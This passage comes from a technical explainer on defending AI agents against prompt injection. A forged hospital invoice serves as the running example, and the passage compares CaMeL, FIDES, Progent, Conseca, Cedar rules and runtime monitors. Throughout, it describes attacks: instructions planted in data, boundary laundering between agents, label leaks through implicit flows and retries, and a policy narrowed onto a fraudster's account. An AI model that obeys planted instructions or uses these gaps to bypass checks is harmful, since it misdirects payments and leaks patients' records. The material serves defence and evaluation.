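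**The system should check a value's labels when the value reaches a tool call.** The policy sets the least trusted and most secret labels allowed for the call itself and for each argument. Costa and colleagues use two general policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. A message may go out only if every recipient is on the reader list for its contents.

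**Only an explicit rule should relax a label.** Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which allows restricted data to be released.

The insurer can write a separate rule for each argument of the payment and the email:

| Value | Label | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, £1,450 | From invoice | May come from the invoice, up to £2,000 | Accept |
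| Account number | From invoice | Must come from the provider registry | Refuse the payment |
| Full medical record, addressed to an outside mailbox | Readable by the claims team and the patient | Every recipient must be a permitted reader | Refuse the email |

The insurer refuses the payment even though the amount is within the limit. The agent can then look up the hospital's account in the registry and pay that one.

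If the hospital really has changed banks, this rule causes a false block, and somebody has to endorse the new account number. A member of staff could telephone the hospital on a number the insurer already holds and then update the registry. Costa and colleagues mention an easier method, in which the system upgrades a document to "trusted" after it passes an injection classifier, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Using this method for the invoice would be a serious mistake, because the fraudster's account would become trusted if the classifier found no injection.

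Endorsement can also save work. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. A person can approve ten separate calls or endorse the email once. However, one endorsement covers everything in the email, including anything the reader missed. Endorsing Howard's algebra quiz would also have endorsed the question that no human reader could see. Kolluri and colleagues offer no equivalent shortcut for secrecy, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer that a person approve each release.

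### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the planning model from reading any outside content. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text, and a privileged model with tools sees only the user's request.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in the pattern. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit them can substitute their own. The agent still follows the correct plan, but it sends the document to the attacker. The forged invoice exploits the same flaw.

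CaMeL closes it by adding labels. For the insurer it would work as follows:

1. A claims handler asks the agent to settle the invoice on a claim. The privileged model, which has not seen the invoice, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and the account, and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. When it needs a value from the invoice, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as a number.
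3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, and tracks which values depend on which others.
4. Before each tool call, a policy takes the name of the tool, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Here the policy denies the payment because the account number came from the invoice. The privileged model could instead write a program, without seeing the invoice, that takes the account number from the registry. The invoice may still determine which branch the program follows, but it cannot add a branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this influence branch steering.

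Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a 2024 test set with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel service and a bank. Researchers pair the tasks with about 35 hostile goals, planted in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. They then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

AgentDojo is now easy for the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of its attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5, but warned that this does not mean the model is immune to attackers who adapt. AgentDojo's successors include their own MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools among several agents; *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates its attacks; and AgentDyn, which adds tasks such as shopping and managing software projects.

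*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 and let four attacks through.

The bank tasks are the closest of these to the insurer's work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on all 16 tasks, three times with each of two models. Without policy checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. Five attacks succeeded without the checks and none with them.

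An insurer still needs the checks, even though planning before reading stops most attacks by itself in those results. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a plan for the task would never include. But AgentDojo's attacks are instructions, and the forged invoice can succeed without one. Paying the invoice is the right plan, so only a check on the source of the account number stops the money going to the wrong place.

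Stronger models lose less performance when they must plan without seeing the received data. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested CaMeL without policy checks in teams of agents, using five models. It cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These figures exclude the further losses from the policy checks that the insurer would need.

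CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence. A sanitizing filter needed almost as many output tokens as CaMeL but far fewer input tokens.

### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

A program written in advance suits a task like "pay this invoice", but in some claims work the agent has to work out what to do as it goes. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next step after each tool result, and tracks labels within it.

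When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. For example, it could forward the hospital's description of a treatment to a medical reviewer. If it needs something from the contents, it has three options:

- It can ask a quarantined model to extract the information, which goes into another hidden variable.
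- It can open the variable, which makes the whole conversation untrusted and blocks consequential actions from then on.
- It can ask the quarantined model for a yes or no, or a choice from a short list. A policy may accept such an answer from an untrusted source because it has no room for an injected instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the short answers, against an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, excluding eight that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. No attacks succeeded against FIDES with policy checks, but 21 succeeded without them because the model could open a variable and carry on.

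The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Same agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Bank | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The middle column shows how labels spread until almost nothing is allowed. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, the conversation becomes untrusted and the checks block every consequential action from then on. Hiding data in variables recovers some of the loss. Travel is an exception because the policy let many of its tools run in an untrusted conversation, so the variables only made the work harder. A better model handles the variables more easily, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. The extra calls to the quarantined model also add delay and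 use more tokens.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the defences, because a firm that relies on people for security would make an undefended agent get approval for every consequential action. They therefore counted only the tasks that agents finished without human help. With o3-mini, the undefended agent finished 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1% by telling the model the labels and policies so that it could plan around them. The argument is good for an insurer whose clerks now approve every payment, but the insurer in the example already lets its agent pay up to £2,000 without approval, so it would lose tasks that the agent now completes.

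Firms no longer have to build this themselves, since Microsoft has released FIDES as a component of its Agent Framework.

### Evidence for a choice and authority to widen it

Labelling a source "trusted" or "untrusted" does not specify what it is trusted to decide. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an agent that may send a report to a partner's designated contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, and a document that the agent retrieves contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. The agent can use the directory as evidence of who the contact is, because the permission left that open. Copying in Bob would go beyond the permission, which only somebody with the authority to change it can widen.

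In the insurer's case, the invoice is evidence for the amount and the registry for the account. Neither can authorize the agent to send out the full record, even though the insurer trusts the registry completely on bank accounts. A useful label must therefore record which decisions a source may influence as well as how reliable it is.

This is also a reason to be cautious about FIDES's short answers. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains almost no information, yet it can cause confidential data to leave the organisation. If the insurer's agent asked a quarantined model whether the patient had consented, a forger could get a "yes" by writing "consent obtained" on the invoice. Limiting an answer's length keeps out new instructions, but it does not give the person who wrote the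 invoice the authority to confirm consent.

A firm can grant some of this authority in advance. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a workflow might accept instructions from a manager's task list, within a fixed set of actions. They also warn that summaries can obscure the source of a statement. If an agent condenses a claim file to "new bank details confirmed", a later reader cannot tell whether the provider team confirmed them or the claim of confirmation came only from the invoice. Zhou and Zhang propose linking each statement in a summary to its source and to the decisions that source may influence.

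### Tasks whose instructions arrive in the document

Some legitimate tasks require the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of the bank tasks in AgentDojo as ones where the right sequence of actions depends on the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. In many of these bank tasks, the agent must read a file and carry out its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks the payment once it has opened the file.

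CaMeL has a related difficulty, since the privileged model has to write its program before it is clear what the data will require. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed no tasks for three AgentDyn agents because it could not plan the tasks completely in advance.

With its checks off, CaMeL can also recreate the weakness it was meant to remove. One bank task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues describe two runs in which the privileged model wrote a program that called the matching tool for each instruction in the file, so the attacker's instructions ran along with the rest.

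Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, allows such tasks through endorsement. The model writes its program before seeing any outside data, and in that program it may mark a particular file's contents as trusted. The agent tests the program in a simulated environment so that error messages from real data cannot influence later drafts. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 30 without endorsement.

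Across three models, attacks against Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the task was to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but so does the legitimate task. Labels cannot distinguish the legitimate file from the hostile one because both come from the same place. The insurer can avoid this problem by not setting tasks that let a document direct the payment. The instruction "Pay this provider the amount on the invoice, to its registered account" takes only the amount from the document, unlike "pay this invoice as it directs".

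### False content that breaks no flow rule

Even that narrower task allows the agent to take the amount from the invoice. If the hospital charged £1,450 for a procedure it had agreed to perform for £900, the amount would carry the right label and be under the limit. The same problem could do more harm if a hospital agent prepared prescriptions from referral letters. The referring doctor's letter is a proper source for the dose, so if the doctor mistakenly wrote 50 milligrams instead of 5, every label would be correct and the patient would get ten times the intended dose.

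An attacker can also interfere with the quarantined model without breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues describe an email containing an instruction to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as its policy permits. The planning model can also make its own mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change the account password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. It saw a large payment and changed the password without opening the transaction's description. The checks allowed this because the agent had used only trusted data.

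Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems, including CaMeL, left the same few kinds of case unresolved, and they take this to be the limit of the method. To catch a wrong price or dose, a firm has to compare the value with something independent, such as an agreed price list or the normal range for the drug. This check belongs in the rules on the arguments of each tool call.

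### Labels lost on the way

The method also fails if a value reaches the check without its label. Garby and colleagues found two ways this can happen in CaMeL. In one, a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the clearing step, so CaMeL never marks the flag as depending on the balance. An email that depends on the flag can then reveal that the customer is rich. The other leak comes from the loop that retries failed programs, because label tracking doesn't cover that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt reveals one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

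FIDES does not block these indirect leaks, because blocking them would rule out too many useful actions. Randori's interpreter tracks them. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that secrets cannot influence public outputs in their model, apart from what someone might infer from a program's failure to finish. They also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot release a secret.

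Agents can also lose the distinction between data and instructions in a more ordinary way, when one hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policy checks, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated this instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which read the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in their larger test.

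Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and tagged data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. No attack succeeded against it in 949 attempts on each of the five models, but it lowered completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. If the insurer uses a helper to prepare payments, the account number has to reach that helper as data, still tagged "from invoice". Otherwise the helper could treat the number as the claims agent's own choice and pay that account.

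## Checking each action before it takes effect

A provenance label protects the insurer only if a program checks it against a rule before payment. This check should happen at the tool call, where it can also use facts that labels don't contain, such as the hospital's registered account and the price the insurer agreed to pay.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent has read the invoice and produces a call to pay £1,450 to St Anne's Hospital, at the account on the invoice, for a particular claim. The check then runs as follows:

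1. The enforcement point intercepts the call. The agent has no other route to the payment system.
2. The enforcement point collects the facts: which agent made the call, for which claims handler, with which tool and arguments, and what the call would affect. It matches "St Anne's" to one entry in the provider registry and reads the hospital's account number and the agreed price from the insurer's own databases.
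3. The decision point evaluates these facts against the policy.
4. The decision point returns a verdict. It can allow the call, deny it, change it (for example, by substituting the registered account) or hold it for a person.
5. If the verdict is to allow, the enforcement point sends the payment system exactly the call that the decision point judged.
6. The enforcement point records the call, the facts, the version of the policy and the verdict, and tells the agent the result or the reason for the refusal.

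The verdict is only as reliable as the facts it is based on. Surapani and colleagues warn against rules that rely on facts supplied by the model they govern. If the agent could fill in a field called "account verified", an invoice with misleading text could lead it to enter "yes". The enforcement point should therefore take only the proposed action from the agent and look up everything else itself.

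A check can also fail when a name is ambiguous. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, when a new employee may also be called Bob. Approving a payment to "Bob" does not establish which one gets the money. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the actual object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms when the operation runs that it reaches the same object.

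### The payment rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing authorization rules. A rule in Cedar names who may act, what they may do and to what, and then adds conditions. The insurer's payment rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"claims-agent",
  action == Action::"payInvoice",
  resource is Provider
)
when {
  context.amountPence <= 200000 &&
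  context.amountPence <= context.agreedPricePence &&
  context.account == resource.registeredAccount
};
```

The resource is the hospital's entry in the registry, and the context holds the other facts about the call. The table shows the results of applying the rule to two calls, assuming the agreed price is £1,450.

| Condition | Pay the account on the invoice | Pay the account in the registry |
|---|---|---|
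| The claims agent is paying a registered provider | True | True |
| The amount is at most £2,000 | True | True |
| The amount is at most the agreed price | True | True |
| The account matches the registry | False | True |
| Verdict | Deny | Allow |

Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, so nobody had to write a rule against fraudsters' accounts. The condition on the agreed price also blocks an inflated charge from a genuine hospital, which labels cannot detect.

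Cedar also has "forbid" rules, which override every permit when they match. The insurer could use one to suspend payments to a hospital under investigation. If Cedar cannot evaluate a rule, for instance because the registry is offline and the account number is missing, it ignores that rule. The payment rule therefore fails closed, because Cedar refuses a payment that no permit allows. But a prohibition that Cedar ignores cannot block a payment that a permit allows. The registry comparison is therefore safer as a condition of the permit than as a separate prohibition.

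Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the insurer has to implement the other outcomes outside it. For example, the enforcement point could hold any payment that failed only on the account number and send it to the staff who maintain the registry. The enforcement point should also validate the arguments before it applies the rule, so that a negative amount or an account number with odd spacing cannot cause a wrong match.

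The insurer could go further and remove the account number from the tool's arguments. The agent would name the provider, the claim and the amount, and the payment system would look up the account. Even if the agent accepted the forged invoice as real, it could not use the tool to send money to the account listed on it.

Checks like these add little delay. Wang and colleagues found that loading a rule averaged 1.42 milliseconds. Testing its conditions averaged another 2.83 milliseconds for an agent that writes code, whose whole runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for one that controls a simulated household robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. Looking up a remote registry would take longer, and waiting for a person to answer would take much longer.

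### Where to put the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a firm can intercept a call. The table applies their comparison to the insurer.

| Place | Information available there | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that take a route the guard does not cover |
| The agent framework, which runs the agent's steps | The task, the earlier steps and any helper agents | Agents and tools outside that framework |
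| A wrapper around one tool | The tool's name and arguments | Anything the tool does beyond its stated job |
| A gateway that forwards calls to many tools | The object, the operation and the limits in the credential | A permitted operation that a hostile document prompted |
| The service itself, such as the payment system | The exact operation and the holder of the credential | A harmful request with a valid credential |
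| The operating system or network | Files, programs and connections | A harmful payment over a permitted connection |

A check close to the model can take more of the task into account but is easier to bypass than one close to the payment, which usually has to run without information about the reason for the payment. The insurer can use this difference to decide where each rule belongs. The payment system can compare an account with the registry because this requires no knowledge of the task, and the rule will then cover clerks and other programs too. A rule that the agent may email only people involved in the current claim depends on the task, so it belongs in the framework. Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers for this reason.

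A check on tool calls can miss some of the routes an agent could use to send data out. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of rules for tool calls that developers can add to the agent's code, or that users can place as a proxy between the agent and its external tools. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, but it does not cover tools built into the agent. If the claims agent had a built-in function for fetching web pages, it could send out a diagnosis as part of a web address even while the proxy checked every email.

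According to Surapani and colleagues, the permission systems in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services can already restrict which tools or services an agent may use, but they do not record which task justifies a particular call or who delegated the authority to make it.

### How a correct policy gets lost

A firm can write the right policy and still permit the wrong action, because several components have to carry the policy out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that grants a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine, as designed, but never receives the limits on recipient and content. It would therefore accept a message to Bob, or a different document.

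Zhou and Zhang express what should have held as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls would allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, so that a message to a particular address becomes "send the summary to Alice". ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Every effect the implementation allows must be one the policy permits.

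An implementation can block some permitted payments and still satisfy the condition, although the insurer loses useful work, but it fails if it allows even one forbidden payment. Suppose the insurer's policy is to pay the provider's registered account up to the agreed price, but the payment system accepts any request under £2,000 from the agent. Then E(M(P)) includes payments to every bank account in the country. The Cedar rule removes those payments only if the payment system applies it or every request has to pass through the component that does. The agent's credential could also carry the limits.

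A computer can verify the condition if the policy and each tool's effects are written in a sufficiently simple formal language, α includes every possible effect, and every action goes through the controls. Including every possible effect is probably the hardest, because it requires knowing everything a tool might do.

### Finding out what a tool does

Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with an effect contract, which describes what the tool may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change elsewhere. The enforcement point would check this contract against the policy before allowing a call. A contract will cause false blocks if it lists effects the tool cannot have, and will let an effect happen unchecked if it omits it. A contract also goes out of date when the tool's effects change, for example if the tool begins forwarding data to an outside company, even if its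 name and arguments stay the same.

A supplier's description of a tool is poor evidence for such a contract. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested this in *ToolGuardian* on eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. They made the malicious ones by hiding harmful code in real open-source tools without changing the descriptions. One malicious tool converts PDFs to text and secretly sends the contents to an outsider. If the insurer used it to read invoices, the call "convert this file" would pass any check on its arguments.

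Ravindran and Deochake added evidence in stages and had a fixed set of logical rules decide which tools to reject.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus the tool's requests to the operating system | 5 | 0 |
| Plus its effects in a trial run with simulated services | 6 | 0 |
| Plus analysis of its source code | 7 | 2 |

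Based on descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones. Watching the tools run helped most. Reading the source code exposed one more malicious tool, but it also revealed powerful functions that two harmless tools contained for good reason. The rules accepted harmless tools only with restrictions. Sixteen tools are too few for reliable error rates, but the results support running an unfamiliar tool in isolation before writing its contract.

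### Rules that people write

In AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues' system, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The rule for the payment to Bob triggers on a transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. Other rules can stop the agent, run a substitute action, or have the model re-examine its own plan. Re-examination gives the weakest protection because it relies on the same model that may have been fooled.

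Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on an agent instructed to write 25 types of risky program. The rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. They flagged 333 programs in all, but the researchers inspected these, judged 58 harmless and let them run. If the rules had blocked every flagged program automatically, about one block in six would have been a mistake. In the robot tests, handwritten rules stopped every hazardous task but lowered the completion rate for safe tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%.

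A regulated firm already has many rules in its manuals, and a model can help turn them into checks. Zhou and Zhang describe ShieldAgent, which extracts logical rules from policy documents, and GuardAgent, which generates code to perform the checks. Both can test only what the system can observe, so a rule such as "Pay only for necessary treatment" cannot become a check unless the system has a record of whether the treatment was necessary.

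The translation can also go wrong. Wang and colleagues had o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rules from traffic laws for a self-driving car. Its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while handwritten rules prevented them in all eight. For a law that limits speed in fog or rain, o1 applied the limit only in the fast lane. To prevent collisions, it made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. In the robot tests, it turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But each of these rules would run without an error message, so the insurer should treat extracted rules as drafts and test them on payments for which its staff already know the correct verdict.

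### Should a model also apply the rules?

A firm could skip formal rules and have a language model judge each call against a written policy. Ravindran and Deochake compared three versions of one policy: hand-coded conditions, a logic program, and a language model with the rules in its prompt. All three received the same structured facts about the tools and the task, and each gave the correct verdict in all 20 scenarios.

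Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so this result confirms that each version implements the rules, but not that the rules would work in an unfamiliar workflow. The versions performed differently once the researchers weakened them. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but left the facts in place, the model got 15 scenarios right, refusing four legitimate requests and allowing a forbidden one. The hand-coded version fell to 12 when simplified, mostly because it no longer detected harmful combinations of steps.

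The model also used an average of 2,748 input tokens and 586 output tokens per decision, whereas Ravindran and Deochake describe the logic program's running cost as negligible. For a payment, the stronger reason to prefer the logic program or a language such as Cedar is that the same facts always produce the same verdict, and an auditor can see which condition failed. A model is still useful for reading messy evidence, as long as the final decision follows a fixed rule.

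### Policies that a model writes for each task

Handwritten rules suit an agent that does the same few jobs every day. But an office assistant may summarise emails and then delete old files, and a permission that one job needs could be dangerous in the other. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) therefore proposes Conseca, in which a model writes a new policy for each task.

Conseca's policy model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and information that the developer has marked as trusted, but not incoming emails or files. It then writes a list of permitted calls, limits on their arguments and a plain-English reason for each limit. Ordinary code enforces this policy. For example, if a user named Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets it send messages with "urgent" in the subject from her account to work addresses, and forbids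 it to delete anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a Conseca prototype on 20 office tasks in five trials. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or email. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and used only one planted email, so it shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how well it would resist determined attackers. Writing a policy can take seconds, compared with milliseconds for checking a call.

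Conseca fixes its policy at the start, but an agent often learns what it needs only as it works. Progent, by Shi and colleagues, lets the policy change during the task. A model writes the first version from the user's request and may propose a new one after each tool result. Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule covers.

What limits the model is a test on each proposed change. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

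A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change widens the agent's permissions and needs approval. If it finds none, the change adds no permissions. The set of permitted calls can therefore shrink between approvals but not grow.

For example, the claims agent might begin with permission to pay St Anne's at any account in the registry. If it then finds which of the hospital's accounts handles this type of claim, Progent can restrict payments to that account without approval. If the invoice leads the model to propose adding the new account, the solver detects the extra permission and Progent requires approval.

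With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% against the undefended agent. On another test set, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every request for wider permissions. The first policy, with no later changes, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a careful reviewer examined the first policy and every request for wider permissions, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed approval. Shi and colleagues report no figures for delay, though every policy update requires extra calls to a model.

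Progent does not address attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests. In both, the attacker misled the agent into booking a different but genuine hotel.

### Does a model-written policy only move the trust problem?

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) questions why Conseca trusts a model to write the rules if a model can't be trusted to choose actions. It argues that the design assumes the policy generator is safe, and that this assumption undermines Conseca's guarantees. It adds that an agent under an attacker's influence could anticipate the policy and propose steps that are each permitted but harmful together.

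Conseca's policy model reads only trusted input, so an attacker cannot dictate the policy through the contents of a forged invoice. This helps, but the protection depends on what the developer trusts. The prototype trusts the names of files and folders. If the agent saved a stranger's attachment under its original name, the stranger could use that name to feed text to the policy model during a later task.

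Clean input also does not ensure a correct policy. In Conseca's published example about urgent emails, the stated reason is that the recipient must be on a list of work contacts, but the rule accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including bob@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to confirm that each reason matches its rule, and suggest that a language simpler than text patterns would help. They acknowledge that, even then, a policy can be no better than the model's understanding of the user and the task, and that a model that isn't allowed to read the data cannot predict which actions the data will require.

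Progent lets the model narrow permissions but not widen them. The solver enforces this even if an injected instruction completely fools the model. However, this guarantees only that a new policy is no broader than the current one. Suppose the first policy, written from the request "settle this invoice", allows a payment of up to £2,000 to any account, because nobody has yet told the model which account to use. The model reads a fraudulent invoice and proposes to allow payments only to the account printed there. The solver correctly finds that this narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change automatically, and the agent may now pay only the fraudster's account.

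A fixed rule prevents this. Progent lets a firm write general policies that apply to every task, and a task's own policy cannot permit a call that a general policy forbids. If a general policy forbids payments outside the registry, the agent cannot make one, even if the task's first policy is poor or an invoice is misleading.

The objection is therefore right that the firm still has to trust the model's first draft and whoever approves later additions. But a policy is easier to check than an agent's behaviour because a person can read it before the task begins, and fixed rules can limit the damage if the policy is wrong. Model-written policies therefore suit an office assistant whose tasks nobody can list in advance. The claims agent needs them less, because one handwritten rule covers every hospital payment. Tsai and Bagdasarian similarly expect developers to keep expert-written policies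 or human confirmation for high-risk actions.

### Counting the harmful actions that remain possible

Most of these tests count successful attacks, which can make a badly designed permission look safe. Suppose the insurer gives its agent general permission to send mail, tests it with 1,000 hostile invoices, and finds that it sends out no medical records. The agent is still permitted to send a record to anyone, and a more persuasive invoice could get it to do so.

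Zhou and Zhang argue that a test should also measure the unauthorized effects that the controls leave possible. They would give each task an explicit statement of what the agent may do, and judge the recorded actions by rules written independently of the system under test. The results would distinguish forbidden actions that the system blocked, forbidden actions that took effect, and legitimate actions that the system refused. The testers would also look for excess permissions that the agent never used, since these do not show up in a successful run.

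It also matters how much harm the remaining attacks could do. Surapani and colleagues note that no standard test scores a defence by how much authority an attacker could reach. If two agents each obeyed 1% of injected instructions, one that could email medical records could do much more harm than one that could only read a price list.

With formal rules, the insurer can measure part of this without staging attacks. It could use a solver to search for any call that its policy allows and that pays an account outside the registry. The solver would find one immediately if the policy contained only the insurer's original payment limits. Adding the Cedar rule means no such call exists, whatever the amount or the wording of the invoice.

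## Rules that depend on what the agent did earlier

The Cedar rule checks each payment separately. This is enough to block payments to unregistered accounts, but some harm arises only from a combination of calls. The claims agent has to open medical records to check that a treatment took place, and it has to email hospitals about their bills, so prohibiting either action would stop its work. But the same two kinds of call leak a record if the agent opens it and then emails its contents to the address on the forged invoice.

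A check without memory receives only the proposed call. If nothing in the email shows where its text came from, the check must return the same verdict whether or not the agent has just opened a record. It must either permit the leak or block every email to an outside address. Provenance labels help here because the record's label carries some of the history along with the text. They help less when the agent has skipped a step, such as confirming an account with the hospital, or when a running total has grown too large.

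### Judging the path as well as the next step

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give rules of this kind a general form. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A identifies the agent, P is its path so far, and s* is its proposed next step. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only A and the type of step, and returns 0 or 1.

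The insurer's email rule needs P, the agent's path so far. It returns 1 if the path includes opening a medical record and the next step sends something to an outside address. A bank's information barrier also needs Σ, because the problem can involve more than one agent. For example, an advisory agent might read about a pending deal and then delegate a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent may have stayed within its own permissions, so the problem is visible only in a record that covers both.

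The monitor can keep a few values up to date, such as whether the agent has opened a record, whether a person has approved the action, and how many steps the agent has taken. It then does not have to reread the whole path before every step.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

This treats the policies as independent, which can cause false blocks. If ten policies each return 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A firm that blocked at 0.5 would refuse a step with a 90% chance of being acceptable under each policy. Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work, also lacks the data to calibrate the probabilities, so the version it has built treats them as severity ratings. The paper reports no experiments. Yes-or-no rules avoid the false blocks caused by combining small probabilities, and they would cover most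 of what the insurer needs.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by observing a program's actions and halting the program when necessary. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every trace t that breaks it meets this condition:

t has a finite prefix p such that p, followed by any continuation, also breaks the rule.

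A rule is a safety property if any breach happens at a definite moment and nothing the agent does later can repair it. "Send no outside email after opening a medical record" is a safety property, because the agent breaks the rule when the email goes out and cannot comply afterwards. The monitor can halt the agent just before it sends the email. Access rules that depend on history are generally safety properties (Basin, 2012).

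The rule "answer every hospital eventually" is not a safety property, because no finite record of the agent's actions can prove a breach. However long a hospital has waited, the agent could still reply. A ten-day deadline would make a breach detectable, but halting the agent on the tenth day would not send the reply.

Basin also points out that the sequence of actions must be enough to determine whether the program complied. This excludes rules that compare one run with another, such as "the email would have read the same whatever the diagnosis". Label tracking avoids the comparison by enforcing a stricter rule about which values may reach the email.

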